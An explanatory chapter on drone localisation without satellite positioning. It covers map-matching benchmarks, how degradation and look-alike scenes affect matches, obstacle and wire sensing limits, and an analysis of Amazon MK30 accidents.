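The correct tile is also always among the test candidates, which is not true for a drone that has strayed off its map. Ranking still returns a top tile in that case.

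Li and colleagues found two further problems in University-1652. The original data had no precise camera coordinates, which are needed to measure errors in metres, so they had to reconstruct the positions from the Google Earth flight paths used to make the drone views. Many of the satellite tiles also overlap, and about half the scenes lie on more than one tile. Recall@1 counts only one tile as right, so a network can be marked wrong for choosing a neighbour that shows much of the same ground. Recall@1 can therefore understate how often a match is usable, and it does not measure how far the resulting position is from the true one. Li and colleagues propose counting as correct any tile that overlaps the right one by more than a set share.

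### Accuracy in metres

Newer systems report errors in metres, and their accuracy depends heavily on how good the drone's initial position estimate is. *PiLoT v2* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the drone starts with a good estimate, such as its last satellite fix, and tracks its position from frame to frame without searching map tiles. The software uses the previous position to select the piece of map that the camera should be seeing, then adjusts the position until the picture and the map match.

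The map combines an aerial photograph, corrected so that every point appears from directly above, with a grid of surface heights. For each frame the software tries 1,210 starting guesses, spread up to 10 metres either way in two directions and up to 9 degrees in heading. It refines these, keeps the best 128, and refines those in finer detail. Motion sensors constrain the result by giving the direction of gravity, which fixes the camera's tilt, and a laser constrains it further by measuring the distance to the ground at the centre of the picture.

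| Test set | Frames | Median error | Within 1 m and 1° | Within 5 m and 5° | Within 10 m and 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCity-6 (simulated) | 22,500 | 0.8 m | 71.3% | 99.99% | 100% |
| UAVScenes (real, Hong Kong) | 18,500 | 2.8 m | 3.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| UAVD4L-2yr (real, Changsha) | 6,300 | 1.6 m | 12.9% | 96.8% | 98.6% |

The paper labels the figures in the fourth column "Recall@1", but they do not measure the share of correct tiles and cannot be compared with scores that do.

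PiLoT v2 processes 17 frames a second, so a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves less than a metre between position fixes. Liu and colleagues measured that speed on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card that draws far too much power for a small drone. The map for the Changsha scenes takes up 472 megabytes, which is small enough to carry, while the original PiLoT needed a 19.5-gigabyte 3D model. The original ran faster, at 28 frames a second, and had about the same median error on those scenes, 1.6 metres.

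Liu and colleagues used unusually good test maps, made from detailed 3D models of the same places rather than from ordinary satellite images. The Changsha flights are the hardest test of map age because they took place long after the map data was collected, when the season, light and buildings had changed. About 90 of those 6,300 frames fell outside the error limits of 10 metres and 10 degrees.

The test program also puts a system back at its true position for the next frame, and records a reset, whenever its error exceeds 20 metres or 20 degrees. PiLoT v2 needed no resets in about 47,000 frames. One of the methods it beat needed 2,399 on the Hong Kong flights alone, so that method's median error of 3.8 metres there is a poor guide to how it would perform without resets. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues removed the 1,210 starting guesses, and PiLoT v2 needed 28 resets.

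Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, start with almost no knowledge of the drone's position. They flew a small consumer drone seven times around Denver at about 100 metres, with the camera pointing straight down, and had the software search for its position within a radius of 6, 9 or 12 kilometres. The largest search area covers about 452 square kilometres and contains up to 277,000 buildings.

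Their system ignores what the ground looks like and compares the arrangement of the buildings:

1. A network marks the buildings in each frame, and the software stitches the marks from successive frames into one small map.
2. The software joins the centres of neighbouring buildings into triangles. It describes each triangle and its three neighbours with 32 numbers, covering the angles, the perimeters and the shapes of the buildings at the corners.
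3. It looks for similar descriptions in a public database of building outlines. Every match implies a position for the drone and counts as a vote for a 100-metre square.
4. It checks the 20 squares with the most votes by laying the drone's buildings over the database's and counting how many pair off one to one. Unpaired buildings on either side lower the score.
5. It corrects the winning position with the last 20 frames.

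An answer within 100 metres counted as correct. The system succeeded on all seven flights when the circle had a radius of 6 or 9 kilometres, and on five when the radius was 12 kilometres. Its final errors ranged from 4.3 to 40.7 metres, and a query took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds on a desktop graphics card. NetVLAD, a well-known network that compares whole pictures, found five of the seven flights at 1 kilometre, two at 3 kilometres and none at 6, even with a compass.

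Seven flights are a small sample, since a system that succeeds only 65% of the time would still get seven out of seven about once in twenty tries. Terlizzi and Fathian flew near midday, mostly in clear weather, and measured the true position with an ordinary satellite receiver, which adds some error.

A wide search could find the drone and a fast tracker could then follow it, but the search is not yet accurate enough to start the tracker reliably. The tracker PiLoT v2 spreads its guesses over about 10 metres, and only two of the seven Denver flights ended with an error that small. The tracker can probably recover from a short interruption without a new search. With the illustrative 1% camera drift from the previous chapter, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would still be within the tracker's range after a minute without a match. With motion sensors alone, the error after a minute was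 36 metres, well outside that range.

### Why matches fail

**Look-alike blocks.** A housing estate with one repeated plan has many places that match the same picture, and a larger search area contains more of them. Terlizzi and Fathian measured this by removing the building shapes from their descriptions, leaving only the triangles. The system then found five of seven flights when searching within 3 kilometres and three within 9, while the full version found all seven at both distances. House layouts often repeat in a big city, and the outline of each house helps tell similar places apart.

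Trukhina and Vashkelis tested the same problem on artificial maps. Each of their 220 trials had ten candidate places, with the wrong ones chosen to resemble the right one. Matching by a summary of what each place contained, such as how much road and water, found the right one 58.6% of the time. Comparing where those features lay raised this to about 95%. They also propose weighting features by rarity, since a straight road lasts for decades but does little to narrow down a drone's position, while a bridge next to an unusual junction can be enough to locate the drone. Their trials did not include this weighting. Fixed weights for how lasting each kind of feature is made no measurable difference in the trials, because matching by layout was already right nearly every time.

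A drone that matches building outlines doesn't have to compare a winter scene with a summer satellite image, but it still has to recognise the buildings. Terlizzi and Fathian made one flight several days after a snowfall. Their system found the right square early in the flight, then lost it because the network began to mark patches of snow as buildings, which changed the triangles around them. It recovered after the drone had covered more ground.

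**Low, slanted views.** A map made from above shows roofs and streets but hardly any walls. A drone at 100 metres with its camera tilted towards the horizon sees mostly walls, with windows and signs that supply plenty of distinct points and no partner on the map. Ye and colleagues filter these points out. They estimate the depth of each part of the picture, work out which way each surface faces, and score it by

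$$a = |n \cdot g|$$

where $n$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface and $g$ is the direction of gravity, both of length one. A flat roof scores 1 and a wall scores 0. The software keeps the points that are both distinct and on fairly level surfaces. In the city scene with the flattest camera angles, this raised the share of pictures placed within 3 metres from 48.4% to 58.6%. That still leaves four in ten outside.

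A slanted view can give a more accurate position than a view from directly above, if the software can match the picture to the map. PiLoT v2 placed 85% of simulated frames within 1 metre and 1 degree when the camera angle ranged widely, and 49% when the camera pointed nearly straight down. Liu and colleagues suggest that a view from directly above loses the perspective of walls and other upright structures, which helps to fix the position.

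Ye and colleagues turned each city map to the drone's true heading and cropped it closely around the true position. In their best scene, 99.7% of pictures were then located to within 3 metres. This fell to 85.3% with a larger piece of map, and to 37.3% with the small piece but no correction for heading. A drone can normally estimate its heading with a compass, but a compass that is badly wrong near steel or power lines could spoil the map matching as well as the steering.

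Accuracy also falls when the map comes from a different source or year than the pictures. Ye and colleagues located 64.5% of pictures to within 3 metres in a set where the map came from the same kind of aerial survey as the pictures, and 53.0% in a set where it came from outside sources such as public map portals.

One new house has little effect on a system like the Denver one. Each building is a corner of about six triangles, so a change to it alters roughly a dozen of the 200 or so descriptions in a map of 104 buildings, and the rest can still match the right square. A whole new estate is a bigger problem because, if most of what the drone can see is missing from the map, the few remaining correct matches may be weaker than chance matches with another district.

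Trukhina and Vashkelis propose giving map features less weight as the map ages, at a rate that depends on the kind of feature, so a field boundary would lose weight sooner than a railway. They also distinguish between features the camera has seen are absent and features it could not see, so a house hidden by a tree does not count as evidence against the correct location. They set the weights by hand, and nobody has yet fitted them to records of how real places change.

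### UAVSat-Deg: what bad pictures do to the match

Nearly all the benchmark scores above come from clear pictures. To test how much that matters, Jiang and colleagues built UAVSat-Deg, which degrades the test pictures of University-1652 and SUES-200 in 27 ways. Nineteen are single faults: four kinds of blur, four of sensor noise, two of digital compression, four of bad lighting, and five of weather. The other eight combine faults, such as rain with motion blur. Each has three strengths, giving 81 degraded versions of every test picture and more than 11.7 million pictures in all.

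The test alters only the drone pictures and leaves the satellite images clear. Every network was trained on clear pictures alone and had no information about what was wrong with a test picture. This is a reasonable simulation of a drone flying in weather it was not trained for.

The table gives Recall@1, in per cent, for finding the right satellite image from a drone picture. The degraded figures are averages over all 27 faults and all three strengths.

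| Network (year) | University-1652, clean | University-1652, degraded | SUES-200, clean | SUES-200, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSRA (2022) | 82.3 | 34.8 | 83.5 | 40.0 |
| Sample4Geo (2023) | 92.7 | 49.2 | 96.9 | 69.4 |
| MuSe-Net (2024) | 74.5 | 45.0 | not tested | not tested |
| MCCG (2024) | 89.6 | 47.0 | 90.1 | 59.1 |
| CAMP (2024) | 94.5 | 52.9 | 97.6 | 67.6 |
| DAC (2024) | 94.7 | 58.0 | 97.5 | 60.9 |
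| CCR (2024) | not tested | not tested | 93.2 | 54.6 |
| MEAN (2025) | 90.8 | 40.7 | 98.1 | 51.9 |
| QDFL (2025) | 95.0 | 65.4 | 97.7 | 70.5 |
| ReLATE (2026) | 95.4 | 69.8 | 98.2 | 73.8 |

Every network scores at least 24 percentage points lower on degraded images than on clear ones. Scores on clear images are also a poor guide to scores on degraded ones, so anyone choosing a network by its published clear-image score could easily pick one of the worst for bad weather. On SUES-200, MEAN ranks second of nine networks on clear images but second from last on degraded ones.

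Matching becomes much less accurate as image faults get more severe. On University-1652, ReLATE's Recall@1 is 87.8% for mild faults, 71.2% for moderate ones and 50.3% for severe ones, while QDFL's falls from 85.4% for mild faults to 44.5% for severe ones. ReLATE gives more weight to the parts of the picture it estimates are still informative, and its lead over QDFL grows from 2.4 points to 5.8 as the faults get worse.

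The combination of fog, rain and snow reduces accuracy the most. In these conditions ReLATE finds the right image for 35.8% of pictures, and the other networks range from 4.6% for FSRA to 37.7% for MuSe-Net, which was designed for changes in weather. ReLATE's accuracy is 36.7% with zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards from its centre, and 43.7% with darkness, rain and fog together. These three conditions are also its worst on SUES-200. Its accuracy is 53.1% with random sensor noise and 56.4% with rain and motion blur. Wind, low contrast and darkness alone have little effect, and ReLATE stays above 90% on each.

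Searching in the opposite direction, from a satellite image to drone pictures, gives higher scores, between 63% and 90% on the degraded University-1652 pictures. This search is easier because the collection holds many drone pictures of each place and only one of them has to rank first. A drone locating itself on a map has to do the harder search, from its own picture to a satellite image.

The faults are all synthetic, made by software that added fog or rain to clear pictures, or blurred or darkened them. Their strengths are rough grades, and "severe" fog has no stated visibility in metres. Real night images contain street lamps, headlights and the effects of long exposures, so the score of over 90% for darkness probably overstates performance at night. None of the 27 faults adds a building or removes leaves from the trees, so the test doesn't measure the effect of an outdated map. The average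 gives every fault equal weight, so a drone that flies mostly on clear days would do better than 70%. The figures are best used to compare networks and as evidence that the 95% applies only to clear weather, which matters when a maker declares a drone's operating conditions.

PiLoT v2 did much better in simulated bad weather, with over 99% of frames within 3 metres and 3 degrees in both fog and darkness. Its task was easier because it started from a roughly known position and could use the gravity and laser readings. The images were also different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that bad weather hurts a search across the map more than it hurts tracking from a known position.

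### Accepting or withholding a match

The software can discard a doubtful match and let the drone continue on odometry until a better one comes. Doing this occasionally adds little position error, because odometry drifts only slightly over a few seconds.

Trukhina and Vashkelis define a false fix as one whose error exceeds what the mission can tolerate. A parcel drone looking for a doorstep might tolerate an error of 3 metres, while a drone crossing open country might tolerate 50 metres, so the same match can be a false fix for one but not the other.

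The software needs some measure of confidence to decide whether to accept a match. The similarity score alone is weak, since in an estate of identical houses the right tile and several wrong ones all score highly. The margin between the best candidate's score and the next is more useful, because it shrinks when two places look alike. Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest also checking whether the roads and buildings match the same place on the map, how much of the view was hidden, and whether the new position fits the odometry.

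Like the acceptance rule in the previous chapter, these measures need to be calibrated on real flights, for example by counting how often a system was right when it reported 99% confidence. A margin that separates correct matches from wrong ones in summer may not do so in fog. Jiang and colleagues state that the reliability values inside ReLATE are not calibrated probabilities.

Stricter checks stop more false fixes but also reject more good ones. Engineers describe this trade-off using coverage, the share of matches that the software accepts, and risk, the share of accepted matches that are false. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold shows how much coverage is lost as risk falls. Trukhina and Vashkelis drew such curves for their artificial maps. Their results show that the method can work but don't include figures for a real drone.

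Suppose a drone matches its camera view to a map once a second during a ten-minute flight, making 600 matches. If the top match is right 95% of the time, which is about the best networks' accuracy on clear pictures, 570 matches are right and 30 are wrong. If a check then passes 98% of the right matches and 10% of the wrong ones, the drone accepts about 559 correct fixes and 3 false ones.

| Share of top matches that are right | Check passes (right / wrong) | Accepted fixes | False fixes accepted | Coverage | Risk |
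|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% / 10% | 562 | 3 | 94% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 90% / 2% | 514 | 0.6 | 86% | 0.1% |
| 71% | 98% / 10% | 435 | 17 | 72% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 98% / 10% | 324 | 30 | 54% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 90% / 2% | 276 | 6 | 46% | 2.2% |

The 71% and 50% rows use ReLATE's scores for moderate and severe faults. In the previous chapter's example, where a false fix was 19 times as bad as a missed one, the drone could accept a match only if it had at most a 5% chance of being false. With the looser check, the average risk is well below 5% on clear pictures but rises above it once fewer than about two-thirds of the top matches are right, because there are more wrong matches for the same check to let through. In practice the check would probably get worse too, since it relies on the same bad pictures.

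These averages assume that each match is right or wrong independently of the one before, but matches from neighbouring frames are not independent. Two frames a second apart show almost the same ground, so whatever caused a wrong match in one, such as a repeated street layout or a snowfield, is usually still there in the next.

The 30 wrong matches in the clear-weather case could all occur in one stretch, while the drone crosses an estate that resembles another one two kilometres away. If the check reacts the same way to every frame of the estate, it passes all 30 or none. It passes them one time in ten, so the average is still three false fixes per flight, but nine flights in ten have none and one in ten has 30 in a row. That run lasts half a minute, in which the drone covers 450 metres at 15 metres per second.

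Single false fixes are fairly easy to deal with. The Kalman filter rejects most sudden jumps, and the software can wait for several frames to agree before it accepts a fix. If errors are independent, the chance that three particular matches in a row are all false and accepted is about one in eight million. Waiting for agreement does not help with the copied estate, because the wrong matches agree with one another. Once the filter has accepted the false position, it may reject correct fixes.

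Comparing the matches with the odometry is a limited check. If the two estates have the same plan and face the same way, the false position moves exactly as the drone does, so the two disagree only when the matched position jumps into the wrong estate and when it leaves. Trukhina and Vashkelis include a term for consistency with odometry in their design, but they have not tested it because they treated every trial as a single frame.

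Covering more ground is a better way to tell similar places apart. The Denver system adds each frame to one growing map, and two estates that match street for street are unlikely to have the same school, car park and main road around them. At a radius of 6 kilometres, the right square first ranked top after 39 selected frames on average, but stayed there only from the 49th. The frames are at most five seconds apart, so a stable answer could take up to four minutes. A drone that accepted the first top-ranked answer as final would sometimes have got a false fix.

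PiLoT v2 has no comparable way to recover from a large error, because it searches for the drone only near the last estimated position. If that estimate is on the wrong estate, the next piece of map will come from the wrong estate too. The test program can reset the estimate to the true position, but that reset is not available in flight.

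## Sensing the ground, wires, cranes and other aircraft

A drone can fly into an unmapped cable even when its position estimate is accurate to the metre. To avoid this, it directly measures its distance to the ground and to obstacles in its way.

### Measuring height and distance

Because a barometer drifts with the weather, many drones add a small lidar that points downwards. It computes the distance from the delay $t$ of the laser echo and the speed of light $c$:

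$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

An echo from 20 metres away takes 133 nanoseconds.

Deciding which echo came from the ground is harder than timing the echo. The light spreads out on its way back, so the echo weakens with the square of the distance, and ground 60 metres down returns 1/900 as much light as ground 2 metres down. If rain or dust 2 metres below the sensor reflects as well as the ground, it needs to block only about a thousandth of the beam to return as much light as the ground at 60 metres.

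The software therefore has to ignore echoes below a set strength. If this threshold is too high, the drone fails to detect the ground over dark or wet surfaces, and if it is too low, the drone can mistake a few raindrops for the ground. Using the last echo of each pulse instead of the first helps, because raindrops are always nearer to the drone than the ground is.

For obstacles, many drones carry a pair of cameras side by side. The same object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the software converts this shift $s$, in pixels, into a distance

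$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 800 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, an object 13 metres away shifts by about 6 pixels, and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel puts the distance out by half a metre. At 50 metres the shift is 1.6 pixels and the same matching error puts the distance out by about 8 metres.

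Side-by-side cameras have trouble judging the distance to horizontal wires. The software finds the same patch in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, but the patches along a wire look alike, so it can match the wrong ones. A third camera mounted above or below the other two solves this.

A neural network can also estimate distance from a single picture. It learns how size, shading and perspective relate to distance from pictures with measured distances. This requires one fewer camera, but the network infers distance rather than measuring it, so it can give a smooth, plausible but wrong answer for a scene unlike any in its training data. Ordinary training also does little to teach the network to detect wires, because it averages the error over all pixels. A wire one pixel wide that crosses a picture of 640 by 480 pixels covers 0.2% of it, so missing every wire would barely raise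 the average error. Engineers can give wire pixels more weight during training.

Radar uses radio waves instead of light, and also measures an object's approach speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It measures direction imprecisely because its beam is wide. The width of the beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 77-gigahertz radar with a 5-centimetre antenna has a beam about 4.5 degrees wide, or about a metre across at 13 metres. A smooth wire reflects radio waves rather like a mirror, so it returns a strong echo only from the stretch that the beam meets at a right angle.

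| Sensor | Rain | Dust | Glare | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | False near echoes, weaker real ones | The same, and rotor wash can raise dust just before landing | Sunlight adds noise and shortens the range | Little effect |
| Stereo cameras | Drops on the lens hide or blur part of the view | Low contrast, fewer matches | Overexposed areas have no detail to match | Few matches without a lamp |
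| Learned depth | Blurred input, but still a complete depth picture | The same | The same | The same, unless trained on night pictures |
| Radar | Slight loss at short range | Almost none | None | None |

Stereo software can usually alert the planner when it finds no match. A depth network gives a distance for every pixel, and it doesn't flag unreliable ones unless its makers also trained it to estimate its own uncertainty.

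### Stopping distance and the width of a wire

How far ahead a drone needs to detect an obstacle depends on its speed $v$, its reaction time $t_r$ and its braking $a$:

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the drone needs 13 metres to stop, 3 metres before it starts to brake and 10 metres while braking. Braking that hard means tilting back by about 27 degrees. The reaction time has to cover everything from exposing the picture to changing the motors' speed.

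A camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels shows an object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ as $fw/Z$ pixels wide. With a focal length of 800 pixels, a cable 10 millimetres thick at 13 metres appears 800 × 0.01 / 13, or about 0.6, pixels wide. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for a crane boom one metre wide, using the drone's stopping distance each time.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of a 10 mm cable | Width of a 1 m crane boom |
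|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4 m | 2 pixels | 200 pixels |
| 10 m/s | 13 m | 0.6 pixels | 62 pixels |
| 15 m/s | 27 m | 0.3 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 20 m/s | 46 m | 0.17 pixels | 17 pixels |
| 32.5 m/s | 115 m | 0.07 pixels | 7 pixels |

Wire detection is therefore limited by what the camera can record as well as by training. More training pictures will not help much when the camera records so little of each wire.

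The limit isn't sharp, though. A cable 0.6 pixels wide still darkens the pixels it crosses, but less than a thicker one would, along a line hundreds of pixels long. If the darkening in each pixel is about as large as the camera's noise, adding up 100 pixels along the line makes the signal ten times as large as the noise. Software that looks for long lines can therefore find wires that are not clearly visible in any single pixel.

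Detecting wires with a camera works less well when the drone is turning. At 30 degrees per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the picture smears by about 4 pixels, which can spread a wire's faint line until it disappears. To save time, some systems also shrink each picture before processing it, and halving the resolution halves the wire's width in pixels.

Madaan, Maturana and Scherer tested a network that detects wires in images in *Wire Detection using Synthetic Data and Dilated Convolutional Networks for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017). They trained it on 67,000 frames from flight videos with artificial wires drawn over them, then refined it on real pictures. Its average precision, which combines the share of wire pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are right, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. On a small onboard computer, it processed a little over three pictures of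 480 by 640 pixels a second, so processing one picture uses up the whole 0.3-second reaction time before the drone does anything. Newer networks and computers should be more accurate and faster. But a pilot or regulator needs to know what share of wires the network misses at the stopping distance, which a per-pixel score doesn't measure.

A designer can also avoid the problem by having the drone fly slowly near the ground, where most wires are. At 5 m/s, the cable in the example is two pixels wide when the drone has to start reacting. Some sensors can detect the magnetic field of a live power line, but these can't detect fibre-optic cables, which have no such field.

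### The MK30's motors stop in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had several accidents involving these sensors since late 2024. It weighs about 36 kilograms, takes off vertically on six propellers and cruises on wings. It flies at up to 73 miles per hour (about 32.5 m/s) and drops its package from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

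On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and was starting to land when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). The second drone's software cut the power at 183 feet (56 metres). *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, is the source for this account and is based on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. A fall from 66 metres takes under four seconds if air resistance is ignored, so the first drone had almost no time to recover.

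According to Bloomberg, false lidar readings caused the software to treat the drones as being on the ground, and a recent update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) describes the change as an increase in the sensors' sensitivity. That would fit the threshold problem above, where accepting weaker echoes also lets in more false ones.

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to the loss of power. The probable cause statement doesn't mention rain. The record also lists the weather as good enough for visual flight, though that doesn't rule out light rain. The evidence that the software update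 was a cause is much stronger than the evidence that rain was.

Bloomberg also found that the MK30 lacks the squat switches that Amazon fitted to the earlier model, the MK27. These metal prongs under the body push in when the drone touches the ground. The MK27 had two of them and a lidar, and its software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Three people familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes.

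A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each of the two switches wrongly signals contact once in 10,000 landings. Under the old rule, a lidar error would stop the motors only if a switch was also wrong, which would happen in about one in 5,000 such cases. With the lidar alone, every such error stops the motors. The old rule's benefit would have been smaller if mud or ice could jam both switches at once.

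Amazon disputes this. Spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators had validated the design, and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Amazon also had a plausible reason for dropping the switches, because the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens and the MK30 normally is not.

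Amazon may be right that the switches were not the only possible protection, but the drone still needed some independent check, because stopping the motors is irreversible. The rule from the chapter on satellite positioning applies here too. If shutting down in the air is 10,000 times as bad as letting the propellers turn for another second on the ground, the software should shut down only when the chance that the drone is still flying is below about 0.01%, and a single lidar can hardly justify that much confidence.

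The barometer would have been a good check. It can be off by several metres, which makes it poor for landing, but the air pressure at 66 metres is about 790 pascals lower than at the ground. Weather would take hours to cause a change that large, if it did at all.

The two crashes also show that a second drone gives little protection when it runs the same software. Both aircraft made the same mistake within four minutes.

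Amazon gave another reason for pausing its deliveries in January 2025, saying that dust near Phoenix could in rare cases interfere with the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing systems on 12 March, and flights resumed in April. Kudrna said the drone now combined several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, but declined to describe how. This is the right fix if the new inputs fail independently of the lidar.

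Amazon had further collisions at Pendleton, where it deliberately tests difficult situations. FLYING reports that two drones collided in September 2024 during tests with a failed engine. On 21 February 2025, an MK30 was substantially damaged in a test of its automatic emergency landing. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff had put a cart in the delivery area on purpose, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering MK30. Such accidents are weaker evidence about ordinary deliveries because the test team set up the hazard.

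### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was injured. The times below come from the NTSB's narratives, reprinted in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| about 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
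| 07:30–08:00 | The crane operator raises the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it, and its data stop at 09:49:03 |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The ground crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane raised just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before anyone at Amazon recorded it, and this one had been up for about two. Crews with better eyesight would still have missed it from the rooftops that morning because it was folded. Either the crews have to scan more often or the drone has to detect cranes itself.

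The second strike is harder to excuse because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first had stopped transmitting in flight, and then flew the same route. Losing contact with a drone in flight is a warning about its route, even if nobody knows the cause. A rule that holds all departures on a route after an unexplained loss of contact would have delayed deliveries by a few minutes and saved the second aircraft.

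The drones' own sensors should also have had a fair chance of detecting the crane. NTSB Reports, an independent copy of the agency's records, lists daylight, calm wind and 10 miles of visibility. A crane is a far larger target than a cable, and a boom a metre wide would cover about 7 pixels at the stopping distance in the earlier table for the MK30's top speed. However, the upper part of this crane was an open lattice, which is harder to detect than a solid boom. A drone cruising on its wings also cannot brake like a hovering one, so it would have to turn or climb.

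The planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the crane operator put the top of the crane at 197.3 feet, so drones flying exactly as planned would have cleared it by less than a metre, which is too little to allow for barometer drift. Yet the operator estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet, while the first drone's last recorded altitude was still about 200 feet when it was about 150 feet away from the crane. Either the estimates from the ground were too low or the drones were lower than their data show. The second drone's data show a drop from about 200 to 60 feet within four seconds, but they end 160 feet beyond the crane, so it was probably already falling after the impact.

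Amazon resumed flights two days later. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) quotes a spokesperson, Terrence Clark, as saying there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them". The company added closer visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. DroneXL interprets the added inspections as an admission that the onboard sensing cannot cope with such obstacles. That goes a little far, since Amazon may only have added a second safeguard, but it is hard to see how the technology worked properly if it was supposed to avoid a crane in clear daylight and failed twice. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause.

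### Cables over back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, dropped its package in a customer's back garden and clipped an overhead internet cable as it climbed away. DroneXL (2025) reports that the drone cut through the cable, then its motors shut down and it came down largely intact. Amazon called this a "safe contingent landing", its name for the automatic emergency landing, and paid for the repair. The NTSB did not investigate because the event fell below its threshold.

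The emergency landing seems to have worked, with minor propeller damage and no injuries. But it began only after the drone had hit something, so it is evidence about the fallback and not about the drone's ability to avoid cables.

In February 2026 another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) cites a witness who filmed it moving slowly towards the building before pieces fell off and the drone crashed. The wall was neither thin nor new, and the slow approach left plenty of time to stop. This would point to a position error, a failed sensor or a steering fault rather than late detection. The FAA opened an investigation, but without its findings these explanations are guesses.

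The most recent accident resembles the one in Waco. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to James Brennan's garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. Brennan noticed it hovering under a wire. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did," he said in Kimmins's *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (2026). Newsradio WOOD's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Michigan Garage After Snagging Wire* (2026) reports that the drone lost a propeller on the fibre-optic cable, then struck a power line and came to rest on a garage roof. It knocked some shingles loose and hurt nobody. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026).

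In both cable strikes the drone descended into the garden without touching the cable and hit it on the way up. After the drop the MK30 climbs vertically, according to FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025). It would have missed the cable if it had retraced its descent exactly. But satellite positions are a few metres out even in good conditions, and a gust can move a hovering drone sideways, so a cable just beside the path down can be directly above the drone a few seconds later.

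Pixel width is a poor explanation for these two accidents. A drone climbing at 3 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking as before, needs 1.8 metres to stop. At that distance a 10-millimetre cable is more than 4 pixels wide, usually against a bright sky, so a camera pointing upwards should be able to show it. It is unclear whether the sensors cover the space directly above the drone, and whether the software checks that space before climbing.

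On the way down, the drone passes within a few metres of the cable at low speed. It could also store anything it detects then in a small local map for the climb. It would then need to detect the cable only once, from whichever position gave the best view.

### Keeping clear of other aircraft

Unlike a crane, which stands still, a helicopter may approach a drone at 60 m/s. Detect-and-avoid means noticing other aircraft and getting out of their way, and a drone has two quite different ways of noticing them.

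Cooperative detection relies on ADS-B broadcasts, which a drone can pick up from many kilometres away, in cloud or darkness, without image recognition. A drone flying at 20 m/s straight towards a helicopter approaching at 60 m/s has about two minutes to react if it detects the helicopter 10 kilometres away. But aircraft that need not carry an ADS-B transmitter, such as gliders and crop dusters, often fly low, where small drones fly. A receiver therefore probably misses a larger share of aircraft there than in the airspace as a whole.

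The drone has to detect the rest with its own camera, radar or microphones, at much shorter range. In the camera from the earlier examples, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, seen head-on at 700 metres, is about 13 pixels across. Its body is about 1.5 pixels wide, and its wings are much less than a pixel thick.

An aircraft on a collision course is the hardest to spot by its movement. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the bearing between them does not change, so the other aircraft stays at the same point in the camera image and only gets bigger, very slowly at first.

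*AirTrack* (2022), by Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, describes a system that tracks other aircraft by processing camera pictures at full resolution and aligning successive pictures to cancel the drone's own motion. They tested it in flight with a Cessna 182 and with a helicopter flying towards a drone under controlled conditions. The system tracked more than 95% of aircraft out to 700 metres.

Whether 700 metres is enough depends on the closing speed. At 80 m/s it gives 8.75 seconds. A drone that takes one second to confirm the track and then descends at 5 m/s needs 7 seconds to get 30 metres lower, which is about the vertical distance that defines a near miss. That leaves less than two seconds to spare, and at 100 m/s there is no time to spare. A drone that is already near the ground cannot descend 30 metres and has to move sideways.

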